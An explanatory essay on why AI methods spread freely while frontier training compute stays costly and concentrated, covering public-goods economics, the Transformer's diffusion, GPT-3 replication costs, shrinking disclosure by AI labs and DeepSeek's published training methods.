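# How AI knowledge spreads while frontier training stays expensive and concentrated

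## What kind of good is AI knowledge, and what kind is compute?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. To build one, a company needs knowledge and compute. The knowledge consists of designs for neural networks, such as the Transformer on which nearly all current language models are based, and many methods for choosing data and running the training. Compute is the work of specialised chips in data centres, and it takes money, electricity and equipment that few organisations have. Knowledge spreads between laboratories through papers, code and people who change jobs, but while a chip is working on one company's model, no other company can use it. Economists developed terms for this contrast long before language models existed, mostly to discuss defence, patents and basic science.

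### How developers build a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts to improve the model's outputs.

Development starts with experiments, in which researchers train many small models to find out which design, data and settings work best, then discard most of them. Next comes pretraining, one long run in which the model predicts the next token (a fragment of text, often a word or part of one) across trillions of tokens, while an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce errors. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. In post-training, the developers adjust the weights further, using sample answers, ratings, and practice on problems whose solutions a program can check, until the model follows instructions and works through long tasks.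 Inference is the use of the finished model. Someone sends a question, and the chips run the model to produce an answer without changing the weights.

Experiments, pretraining, post-training and inference all use chip time. The first three produce files and know-how that the company can reuse. Inference produces an answer, and the next question needs more chip time.

### Four kinds of goods

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. It is excludable if its owner can stop people from using it without paying or getting permission. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of goods, and most of what matters in AI falls into three of them.

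| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | *Private goods*: bread, cars, an hour of chip time | *Club goods*: cable television, an unpublished training method, closed weights, paid access to a model (while it is uncrowded) |
| **Hard to exclude** | *Common-pool goods*: fisheries, groundwater | *Public goods*: national defence, a published paper, open weights |

An hour of chip time is easy to classify. Once someone has used it, nobody else can, and the owner of the data centre decides who gets it. A published paper is almost as easy to classify. Reading it doesn't use it up, and after publication the author has no practical way to stop anyone from using the idea.

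Open weights are a model's downloadable parameters. The developer usually withholds the training data and full recipe. Anyone who has the weights can pass them on, and the developer cannot recall them. Licences forbid some uses, so a lawyer might class open weights as slightly closer to club goods. Closed weights are kept on the developer's own servers and protected by security measures and law. They are still non-rival, because a thief who copied them would leave the developer with a working model.

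Unpublished training methods cause the most confusion, because a secret feels like a possession. Secrecy limits who can use an idea, but it does not make the idea rival. Suppose a laboratory finds a way of ordering its data that saves a tenth of the compute in every training run, and tells nobody. A year later, a competitor discovers the same method. The first laboratory may lose customers and the profit it made as the only user, but the method still saves it a tenth of the compute in every run.

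Paid access to a model combines two goods, the use of non-rival weights and a share of rival chip time. Hedoin, in *On the Production and Dissemination of Knowledge in the AI Era*, warns that AI companies could turn knowledge into a club good, much as academic publishers did with journal articles, where a subscriber pays once and then reads without limit. But the essay also notes that AI companies have been cutting the number of tokens a given price buys, and that a top subscription costs around $200 a month against about $25 for the cheapest. Unlike a journal publisher, an AI company has to ration its service when its chips are busy, which makes access more like a private good.

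None of the six items is a common-pool good. A university computing cluster that all staff could use without a quota would be one, and overuse would create a queue, much as overfishing depletes a shared fishery.

Scholars disagree about how fixed these placings are. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treats rivalry as purely technological and excludability as a matter of both technology and law. According to *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020), Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, went further and held that both properties come in degrees and depend on the technology and institutions of the day. The disagreement hardly matters for a formula or a chip-hour, but it does for paid access, because a provider can make a crowded service uncrowded again by buying more servers.

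### Why markets underfund ideas, and how firms invest anyway

The economist Kenneth Arrow set out the classic case for expecting too little research from private firms in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). First, research is risky. Nobody can predict what it will yield, and insurance helps little, because a researcher insured against failure has less reason to succeed. A large company can insure itself, imperfectly, by running many projects that are each small relative to its revenue. Second, it is hard to get paid for information. Any buyer can reproduce it for almost nothing and resell it, staff take it to their next employer, and using it in a product reveals part of it. Third, information costs the same to discover whether one factory uses it or a thousand do. The efficient price for one more user is therefore about zero, and at that price the discoverer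 never recovers the cost.

Ideas are also hard to sell because of what Arrow called a paradox. The buyer does not know what the information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost." A laboratory selling its data-ordering trick would have to describe it well enough to justify the price, and the description might be all the buyer needed.

Patents help only in part. If someone discovers that a metal resists high heat, a complete system of property rights would charge everyone who used the metal for that reason, the next inventor who tested related metals because of the discovery, and everyone who gained from those tests. No patent office could administer such a system. Arrow argued that easy copying discourages research, but that when a firm does capture the value of an idea, other people use the idea less than they should. He expected underinvestment to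 be worst in basic research, whose main use is as an input to more research, and concluded that governments or other bodies outside the profit system would have to pay for much of it.

Yet private firms, including AI companies, pay for a great deal of research, which Arrow's argument alone would make surprising. Romer argues that the technology behind economic growth is non-rival and *partially* excludable, which makes it neither an ordinary good nor a public one. In his account, firms invest in it for the part they can keep to themselves.

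The argument needs a little algebra. Write a firm's output as F(A, X), where A stands for designs and X for all the rival inputs, such as machines and labour. A firm that doubles X can use the old design in the new factory, so its output doubles:

F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

If better designs are worth anything at all, doubling the design effort as well gives more than double:

F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X)

This is what economists mean by increasing returns. Romer illustrates it with a maker of disk drives. Ten thousand hours of engineering produce the design of a 20-megabyte drive, and a $10 million factory with 100 workers turns out 100,000 of them a year. A second factory with a second workforce doubles the storage produced, with no new engineering. Had the firm spent 20,000 hours and arrived at a 30-megabyte drive, two factories would produce three times the original storage from twice the inputs. (Romer's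 text gives the totals in trillions of megabytes, which should be trillions of bytes.)

If competition pushes the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, wages and the return on the factory use up all the revenue, and nothing is left to pay for the engineers' 10,000 hours. A firm that pays for designs must therefore be able to charge more than production cost, which requires keeping some competitors from using the design for some time. In AI, A would be the training methods and X the chips, power and working hours. A method that saves a tenth of the compute does so on both small and huge clusters, so it is worth more money to whoever owns more chips.

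### What "global public good" adds, and whether it fits AI

A global public good is a public good whose benefits cross borders. In *Knowledge as a Global Public Good*, Stiglitz lists economic stability, security, the environment, humanitarian assistance and knowledge as global public goods. A mathematical theorem is as true in Russia as in the United States. Someone who teaches it to another person still knows it, and once it is published, nobody can stop others from using it. Some knowledge is local, such as knowledge of a country's weather or institutions, but most science is not.

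When knowledge is a global public good, Arrow's problem applies to governments as well as firms. A government that pays for research collects only part of the benefit, and no world treasury exists to make up the difference. Economists speak of knowledge spillovers, benefits that others get from someone's research without paying its full cost. For a global public good, many of the beneficiaries are foreigners who pay no tax to the government that funded the work. Stiglitz concluded that the international community has a collective responsibility for producing and spreading knowledge.

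He called knowledge an impure public good because firms keep trade secrets. But secrets leak through products. A competitor who buys a new alloy can analyse its composition, even if the method of making it stays hidden. When rayon came on the market, other chemists learned that a synthetic fibre was possible, which was valuable in itself and led them to look for others. Similarly, a company that sells access to an AI model shows everyone at least what such a model can do.

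Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, apply the theory to language models and call them quasi-public goods, because a model can serve millions of people at little extra cost while its owner can still turn people away. They support this with an index of "publicness" that averages three scores between 0 and 1: one for non-rivalry, one for non-excludability, and one for the balance of good and bad effects on third parties. Two open-weight model families score highest, Meta's Llama at 0.767 and Qwen at 0.633, followed by the closed services Claude (0.537), Gemini (0.520) and ChatGPT (0.383).

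The non-rivalry score has a serious flaw. Zhang and Zhang calculate it from capacity, for which limits on users' requests stand in, and from the number of users or downloads, with a heavier load counting against the model. That is a measure of how crowded a service is. It has no bearing on whether the *weights* are rival, and it gives Llama 1.00 and Qwen 0.30 although both are files that anyone can copy without wearing them out. The ranking hangs on it, too. Average only the other two scores and Qwen leads Llama by 0.80 to 0.65, while Claude drops from third place to last. (Zhang and Zhang credit Llama's first place to its effects on third parties, but on that score their own table has Qwen ahead, 0.60 to 0.55.)

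Their finding about exclusion is more convincing. They score OpenAI's non-excludability at 0.85 for GPT-2 in 2019, when it published the model's weights, and 0.25 for GPT-4 in 2023, when it kept them private. The exact figures are judgement calls, but non-excludability clearly fell, and it fell because of OpenAI's decision about what to release. The label "quasi-public good" covers both non-rival weights and rival chip time, and it is usually more informative to consider the two separately.

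### Why free knowledge is not free to use

A person can know part of what a technique requires and still be unable to use it. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed the spread of a new type of gas laser from a Canadian defence laboratory to seven laboratories in Britain. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Despite a considerable literature, nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had one, or hired someone from it.

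Years later, in Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained that readers working from a circuit diagram naturally set the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode. Know-how that people carry but written descriptions leave out is called tacit knowledge. Experts often do not know which details matter. One British laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the fine tolerances it believed necessary, while an American one succeeded completely with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

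Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always gives enough detail to prove that its authors succeeded, but never enough for a reader to repeat the work. An outside reader can't easily tell whether a missing detail was withheld or is tacit. Copying is easier in AI than in laser-building in one respect, because published code also runs on the copier's machine, whereas a circuit diagram doesn't specify the length of the wires. Knowing what to try when a large training run goes wrong is more like knowing how to build the laser.

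Organisations have a similar problem. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Research therefore both produces new knowledge and keeps the firm able to understand knowledge produced elsewhere. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may be locked out for good, because it no longer notices which developments matter and because starting again costs more each year. Hiring only partly solves this, since new staff need time to learn how the firm works. In AI, building this capacity involves running experiments, so absorbing even a free idea takes some expensive compute.

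Archibugi and Filippetti (2015), in *Knowledge as global public good*, conclude that free-riding works less well with knowledge than with other public goods. Stiglitz's answer to part of this was that a public lake is no less public because fetching water from it takes effort. The two positions are compatible, because learning takes effort from each user, but that effort does not increase when others have already learned. Romer distinguishes skills from designs. A skill is tied to a body, so its owner cannot be in two places at once, and teaching a second person to add takes as much effort as teaching the first. An experienced researcher's know-how is therefore a rival good, which companies can bid for, until somebody manages to write it down.

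### What each user must buy again

Take a newcomer who has the papers, the code and the people. The remaining need is compute, and its size is a matter of arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. For a standard model that uses all its parameters on every token, training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. So a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about

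6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That total is the model's training compute. An H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on such a job. At that rate, training would take more than 470 years on one chip or about 17 days on ten thousand. Either way, it would use some four million chip-hours, not counting experiments or failed runs. Once the model is trained, a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a thirty-billionth of the training compute.

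Developers know roughly what a larger run will bring them, because they have scaling laws: fitted formulas that predict how a model's error falls as training compute, data and size grow. In simplified form,

L = E + k·C^(−α)

where L is the error in predicting text, C the training compute, E a floor that no amount of compute removes, and k and α numbers fitted to smaller runs. With α at 0.1, chosen here for illustration, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes roughly a thousand times the compute. The formula covers prediction error, and what a given drop in error does for useful abilities is harder to foresee. Better methods shift the whole curve, so that the same error takes less compute; researchers call this algorithmic progress.

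A scaling law is a non-rival idea, so any laboratory can use the formula to estimate what the chip time for a training run will cost. Anyone can copy such knowledge at almost no cost, but each laboratory that trains a frontier model from scratch must buy its own chip time. If ideas were all that mattered, frontier models should be everywhere by now. Chips alone aren't enough either, since the companies with the most chips would then have little reason to keep their methods secret.

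## How did the Transformer spread from one company to the whole field?

In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the Transformer, a new design for translation software. Their paper described it in enough detail for others to rebuild it, and the experiments needed so little compute that a well-equipped university department could have repeated them. Within eighteen months OpenAI and Google had each built an influential language model on this design. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a far larger Transformer that other organisations found much harder to copy.

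### How the Transformer works

The leading translation systems of the time used recurrent neural networks, often a type called the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it updates at each step. In early systems, a second network then wrote the translation from the final summary alone. Everything had to fit into that one summary, and translation broke down on long sentences, according to slides from a Google talk at IWSLT (2017), a translation workshop. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, working at universities in Bremen and Montreal, introduced attention, which let the second network draw on every position in the source sentence, with more weight on the relevant ones.

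The recurrent network underneath still worked one token at a time. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed it and kept the attention. Their central formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what information is relevant to the token, the key is what queries are matched against, and the value is the information the token passes on. Q, K and V are tables of these lists, with one row per token, and d is the length of each query and key. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ (K with its rows and columns swapped) compares every query with every key and gives a score for each pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

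In the sentence "The pump failed because its filter had clogged", the query for "its" might score 16 against the key for "pump" and 0 against those for "failed" and "filter". (This example ignores the other words.) The paper uses queries and keys of length d = 64, so dividing by √d turns the scores into 2, 0 and 0, and softmax gives "pump" 79% of the weight. Without the division, "pump" would get more than 99.9999%. Longer queries and keys tend to produce larger scores, and when softmax gives one word nearly all the weight, small changes to the queries and keys barely alter the result, which makes it hard for training to improve them. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled scores had performed badly, and divided by √d to counteract it.

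The model runs eight of these calculations in parallel, because a single weighted average blurs different relationships between words. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the model also adds a pattern of sine and cosine values that marks each token's position. One stack of layers, the encoder, processes the source sentence, and another, the decoder, generates the translation. Each position in the decoder can use only the words already generated.

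Attention suits AI chips, which carry out thousands of multiplications at once. A recurrent network leaves most of that capacity idle because step 500 needs the result of step 499. Engineers could use some of it by processing several texts together, but with long texts they ran out of memory. Attention compares tokens in one large matrix multiplication, so during training the Transformer processes all positions of a text at once. When it writes, it still produces one token after another. Attention also makes distant words easier to connect. In a recurrent network, information from the first word of a 1,000-word text passes through 999 updates to reach the last, while attention takes one step.

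The disadvantage of attention is that doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. For n tokens, each represented by w numbers, an attention layer takes on the order of n²·w operations and a recurrent layer n·w². With a w of 512, as in the paper's smaller model, an attention layer needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-token document.

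### What the experiments cost

The larger Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on the standard English-to-German test. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The previous best score, two points lower, came from an ensemble, a group of models that produce a joint answer. On English to French, the larger Transformer scored 41.8, against 41.29 for the best ensemble, with about a fiftieth of the training compute. It trained in three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The smaller Transformer trained in twelve hours and still beat every earlier system on German, though not on French.

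Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated that training every model in the Transformer paper took a total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This leaves out unreported experiments and all the earlier research. It may be low even for the reported models, because the Transformer paper's table lists 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the larger model, and the team trained one for each language pair. But the order of magnitude is reliable. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a single H100 could do that much computation in little more than a day.

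Barnett estimates that training a frontier model in 2025 took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 250,000 to 2.5 million times the compute used for all the Transformer experiments combined, and the ratio is probably higher for the largest runs of 2026.

### How the design and its authors left Google

Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the paper, had spent much of the project writing tensor2tensor, a software library that Google released in the same month as the paper, so outsiders could run the model without rebuilding it. In June 2018 OpenAI published GPT-1, which kept only the decoder and learned by predicting the next token. That October Google published BERT, which kept only the encoder and learned by filling in missing words, and soon released its weights. Later chatbots mostly used GPT-1's decoder-only design. According to Wolfe's *Decoder-Only Transformers*, the step to modern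 language models involved making the model much larger, modifying it slightly and training it more extensively.

Universities picked up the ideas just as quickly. At the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Fung and Mak (2018) added the Transformer's parallel attention calculations to a recurrent translation model in *Multi-Head Attention for End-to-End Neural Machine Translation*. They noted that other groups had already used the method for speech recognition and voice search. In early 2019, University of Toronto students built attention-based translation models for *CSC421 Winter 2019 Programming Assignment 3* (2019). Open libraries made the work easier. The start-up Hugging Face published its own version of BERT in November 2018 and later added hundreds of other models. With the *x-transformers* library on GitHub, a programmer can now set up an encoder with the dimensions of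 the smaller 2017 model in about ten lines of code.

Researchers also applied the design beyond language. In 2020 a Google team cut images into small squares and gave them to a Transformer as if they were words, and DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, used attention in AlphaFold 2 to predict the shapes of proteins.

All eight authors eventually left Google. Gomez and Illia Polosukhin had left by the time the paper came out. Gomez later co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Polosukhin started the company that became NEAR. Kaiser went to OpenAI, and Jakob Uszkoreit co-founded Inceptive, a biotechnology company. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar co-founded two AI companies, Adept and Essential AI. Llion Jones left last, in 2023, and co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo.

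Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI, after Google had been slow to release generative AI products, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. Google got him back in 2024, along with a team of his researchers, for a reported $2.7 billion. Less than two years later, he announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). By then, anyone could use the attention formula for free. The companies were bidding for his time and his judgement about what to try next, which only one of them could have.

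### What Google's patent did and did not prevent

Google applied for a patent on the Transformer on 23 May 2017, about three weeks before the paper appeared. In principle, a patent lets its owner stop others from using a published idea, so Google could have published the Transformer and still charged everyone who built one. The US patent office granted a first patent in 2019 and a second in July 2020.

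Google's second Transformer patent, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), may cover models that have only a decoder, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and its successors. Its abstract describes an encoder, but a patent's legal reach depends on its claims, and claim 1 describes a decoder and names no encoder. This casts doubt on the widespread view, which a commenter sets out in *Is the current legal situation with patents different?*, that Google's patent covers only models with both an encoder and a decoder. Claim 1 does require the decoder's input to include a representation of each item in the input sequence. A court might take that to mean an encoder's output, or it might decide that an ordinary prompt qualifies.

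Google also applied for a patent specifically on the GPT-style design, in *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Goodrich and colleagues, 2020). US patents under that title date from January 2023, January 2024 and July 2025, according to the inventor listings in Trea's *Ryan Sepassi* and Patent Leaderboard's *Etienne Pot*.

Google's patents did not stop OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic or the Chinese laboratories from building Transformers, and there is no publicly known case of Google suing anyone for doing so. The patents' main use so far may be defensive, since Google could use them to counter-sue a competitor that sued it over another patent. The lawyer Dina Blikshteyn, in Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn in Bloomberg Law* (2024), calls stockpiling patents for defense a well-established strategy, and OpenAI pledged in 2024 to use its own patents only defensively.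 Publishing the Transformer paper was already enough to stop anyone else from validly patenting the same design later. Google could still decide to sue, but it would be suing over a method that its competitors have used openly for years.

### GPT-3 was harder to copy

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, nearly 8,000 times Barnett's total for the Transformer experiments. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020 but kept the weights private and sold access to it. Ben Cottier, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, studied how similar models spread in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it used all its parameters on every token, learned by predicting text and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train.

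Seven months after GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, but waited another year to publish it. Other companies began producing models like GPT-3 in May 2021. Meta was the first to report success at deliberately replicating GPT-3, with OPT-175B in May 2022, two years after the original. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, had the same aim but ran short of chips and stopped at a model with 20 billion parameters.

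Cottier was 85% confident that every group that succeeded in those two years was either a specialist machine-learning company with more than $10 million in capital or a partnership that included one. Hugging Face and hundreds of volunteers, for example, built the BLOOM model with computing time from French state research agencies. No university, very small company or government laboratory is known to have succeeded alone.

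His estimates for the original and for Meta's version, with 90% confidence intervals where he gave them, are:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

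Most of the saving came from hardware, since Meta's A100 chips were up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI had used. Meta also reported getting 47% of its chips' theoretical speed, compared with 21% for OpenAI. But OPT-175B, Meta's copy, did about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks. That only just met the study's definition of a replication, and later evidence suggested a wider gap. Cottier has since written that he would probably no longer call it a successful replication. If it wasn't one, two years is too short an estimate, and Meta's $1.7 million paid for a weaker model.

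Cottier judged that compute was the main obstacle for most organisations, followed by a shortage of people who had trained large models before. He estimated, with wide margins of error, that total compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw data. The first ratio exaggerates the gap between compute and talent as obstacles, because salaries understate how hard it is to find the right people. Compute can also partly substitute for talent, and talent for compute. Cottier thought only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with $2 million for compute, because they would waste so little of it, but that four people with two years' experience between them could do it with $10 million.

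Missing code and missing detail were smaller obstacles. OpenAI kept its training software private, but Nvidia and Microsoft released tools for the same job, and most of the necessary methods had been published. Some publications also lowered the cost of training. In March 2022, DeepMind published new scaling laws showing that a smaller model trained on more text could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute.

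DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the chips, the engineers and the data. According to Cottier, they lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful and that scaling up had such predictable benefits. OpenAI gave everyone that insight when it published its papers. Cottier's best guess is that without those papers, anyone else would have taken another six months, with a range of one to 18, to discover either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it. He also ranked publicity about GPT-3 first among the things that sped up its imitators, ahead of donated compute and open-source tools.

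This is one researcher's study of one model, and many of the figures are rough, but two other cases fit its account of compute. GPT-2 needed about a hundredth of GPT-3's compute and seems to have been easier to replicate, although OpenAI had also released smaller versions of it to work from. The image generator Stable Diffusion took a sixth of GPT-3's compute and used newer chips, which Cottier estimated made it roughly 36 times cheaper overall. Within months, it matched much of what OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could do.

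### Would others have found it, and what did Google lose?

Other groups were close to the Transformer in 2017. DeepMind's ByteNet and Facebook's ConvS2S had already replaced recurrence with convolution, which combines neighbouring words and can also run in parallel. But the number of steps needed to connect two words grew with the distance between them, slowly in ByteNet and in direct proportion in ConvS2S. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh had already built attention within a single text into an LSTM in 2016, and the patent examiner cited their paper. The same year, Uszkoreit and others at Google used attention without any recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages* (2024) calls an attention-only translation model "a natural line of investigation" once attention existed, although that is easier to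 see in hindsight.

The Transformer's components had already been published and Facebook was working on the same bottleneck, so somebody else would probably have published a similar design within a year or two. No one has measured this, and Cottier's six-month figure is for a bigger training run, not a new design. The field might instead have settled on convolution for a while, especially since the Transformer's advantage over older designs is smaller in small models.

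By publishing, Google gave up perhaps that year or two of exclusive use. OpenAI built ChatGPT on the design, and Microsoft put a closely related model into its Bing search engine in February 2023, a month before Google released its own chatbot, Bard (Fortune, 2023). Google had been using the Transformer for more than five years by then. It was late because it had been slow to turn its models into products, which secrecy would not have changed. In return for publishing, Google could use everything that outsiders added. OpenAI showed what a decoder alone could do, and in 2022 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published FlashAttention, a much faster way of computing the same formula. By 2026 Google's Gemini was among the strongest models in the world.

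Secrecy would have been hard to maintain anyway. Two of the eight inventors had left the company before the paper was published, and the other six left within about six years.

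## How do ideas leave a laboratory now that many companies publish less?

Google published the Transformer in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild it. By 2026 the leading US companies no longer published that much detail about their best models. Competitors still learn many of their methods because researchers change jobs and talk to each other, other developers publish similar work, and each successful product shows that it can be built.

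### What companies now leave out

When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that mostly reports safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers those tests at length but gives the model's training only two short paragraphs. In them, OpenAI reports that it filtered its data and taught the model to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The card gives no figures for the model's size, data or compute.

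OpenAI used to publish much more. Its GPT-3 paper gave the number of parameters, the compute and the mix of data. Talisman's *When the Commons Disappears* dates the change to March 2023, when OpenAI withheld all of this for GPT-4 and cited both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more, since either would lead to the same omissions.

Similarly, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has less than a page on training data and process. The full document is 319 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

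European law has made companies disclose a little more. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so, although several small open-source teams had. By September, OpenAI had published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which lists the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens, the top bracket on the form. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had reported 14.8 trillion for a model in 2024, so a competitor learns almost nothing from the bracket. It is more useful to know that OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write some of the training data, and that it collected the newest data less than a month before release.

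*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier and close to the 2023 average of 37. The average fell partly because the researchers changed the questions and added companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025.

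DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30, which shows that releasing weights did not guarantee a good score. The index also covers data sources, usage policies and effects on society, so a company can explain its algorithms thoroughly and still score badly.

### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek is the best example of a company that still publishes its methods. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Anyone could download the weights, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described how the company had trained the model. That September, Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a supplement on the training software, settings and choice of algorithm.

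The central finding was that a model could learn to reason mostly from rewards for correct answers. DeepSeek first trained a version, R1-Zero, this way, without giving it worked examples. R1-Zero's answers sometimes mixed languages and were hard to read, so for R1 the company added examples and further rounds of training. On a mathematics benchmark R1-Zero scored 77.9% and R1 79.8%, according to Nature Asia, so the extra stages improved its mathematics only slightly. The January report also described two approaches DeepSeek had tried and abandoned. Describing abandoned approaches saves other laboratories chip time, and companies that keep their methods secret rarely do it.

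Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that peer reviewers got DeepSeek to clarify what kinds of data it had used, and that the paper's supplement gave the cost of the reasoning training for the first time, $294,000. That comes on top of about $6 million for the underlying model, and neither figure includes earlier experiments. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, told Science News, for *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, that the company had "basically showed its hand," although the training data stayed private.

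| | GPT-3 (2020) | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 671 billion, 37 billion active per token | Undisclosed |
| Compute | Disclosed | Cost of the final runs | Undisclosed |
| Training data | Named sources and their shares | General kinds | General kinds, one named source, broad size ranges |
| Training method | Detailed | Detailed | One paragraph |
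| Weights | Private | Downloadable | Private |

Other Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, also publish technical reports with their models. Talisman attributes this to a research culture that treats sharing as an obligation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that this openness will last. Baidu, the Chinese search company, dropped its commitment to closed models after R1's success, while Alibaba has recently shown signs of moving toward them. Meta, long the main American advocate of open weights, has wavered too. Companies that change their policy this readily are probably following their business interests, and they could stop publishing if those interests changed.

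### What papers and code carry

A written method can spread as fast as people can read it. R1's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a good example, because its central step fits on one line. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each a reward r, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets a score:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

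Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one answer in four is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. PPO, the usual method before GRPO, needed a second neural network to estimate the model's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and compute.

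DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. Hugging Face later added it to its free training library, so programmers can use it without writing the algorithm themselves. In July 2025, Moonshot published MuonClip, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. According to Talisman, it appeared in other laboratories' research within months.

DeepSeek published the algorithm but not the problems it used for training. A developer who wants to use the algorithm needs a large supply of problems that its model solves some of the time. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

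### What people carry to their next employer

A researcher who changes jobs brings tacit knowledge and the results of unpublished experiments. The researcher can start sharing these on the first day at the new company, though adapting them to different software and chips may take weeks.

Researchers move in both directions between rich and poor laboratories, but the rich ones pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

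Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used a database of about 535 million employment records to trace job moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They counted a move as AI-related if the description of the job the person left contained any of 213 terms. Among companies that hired anyone from such jobs, the top tenth made 55.8% of the hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Part of this rise could be a result of moves becoming more common, because when they are rare, many of these companies hire just one person and the shares look fairly equal. For all other jobs, the top tenth's share was higher, at about 83%, but barely changed.

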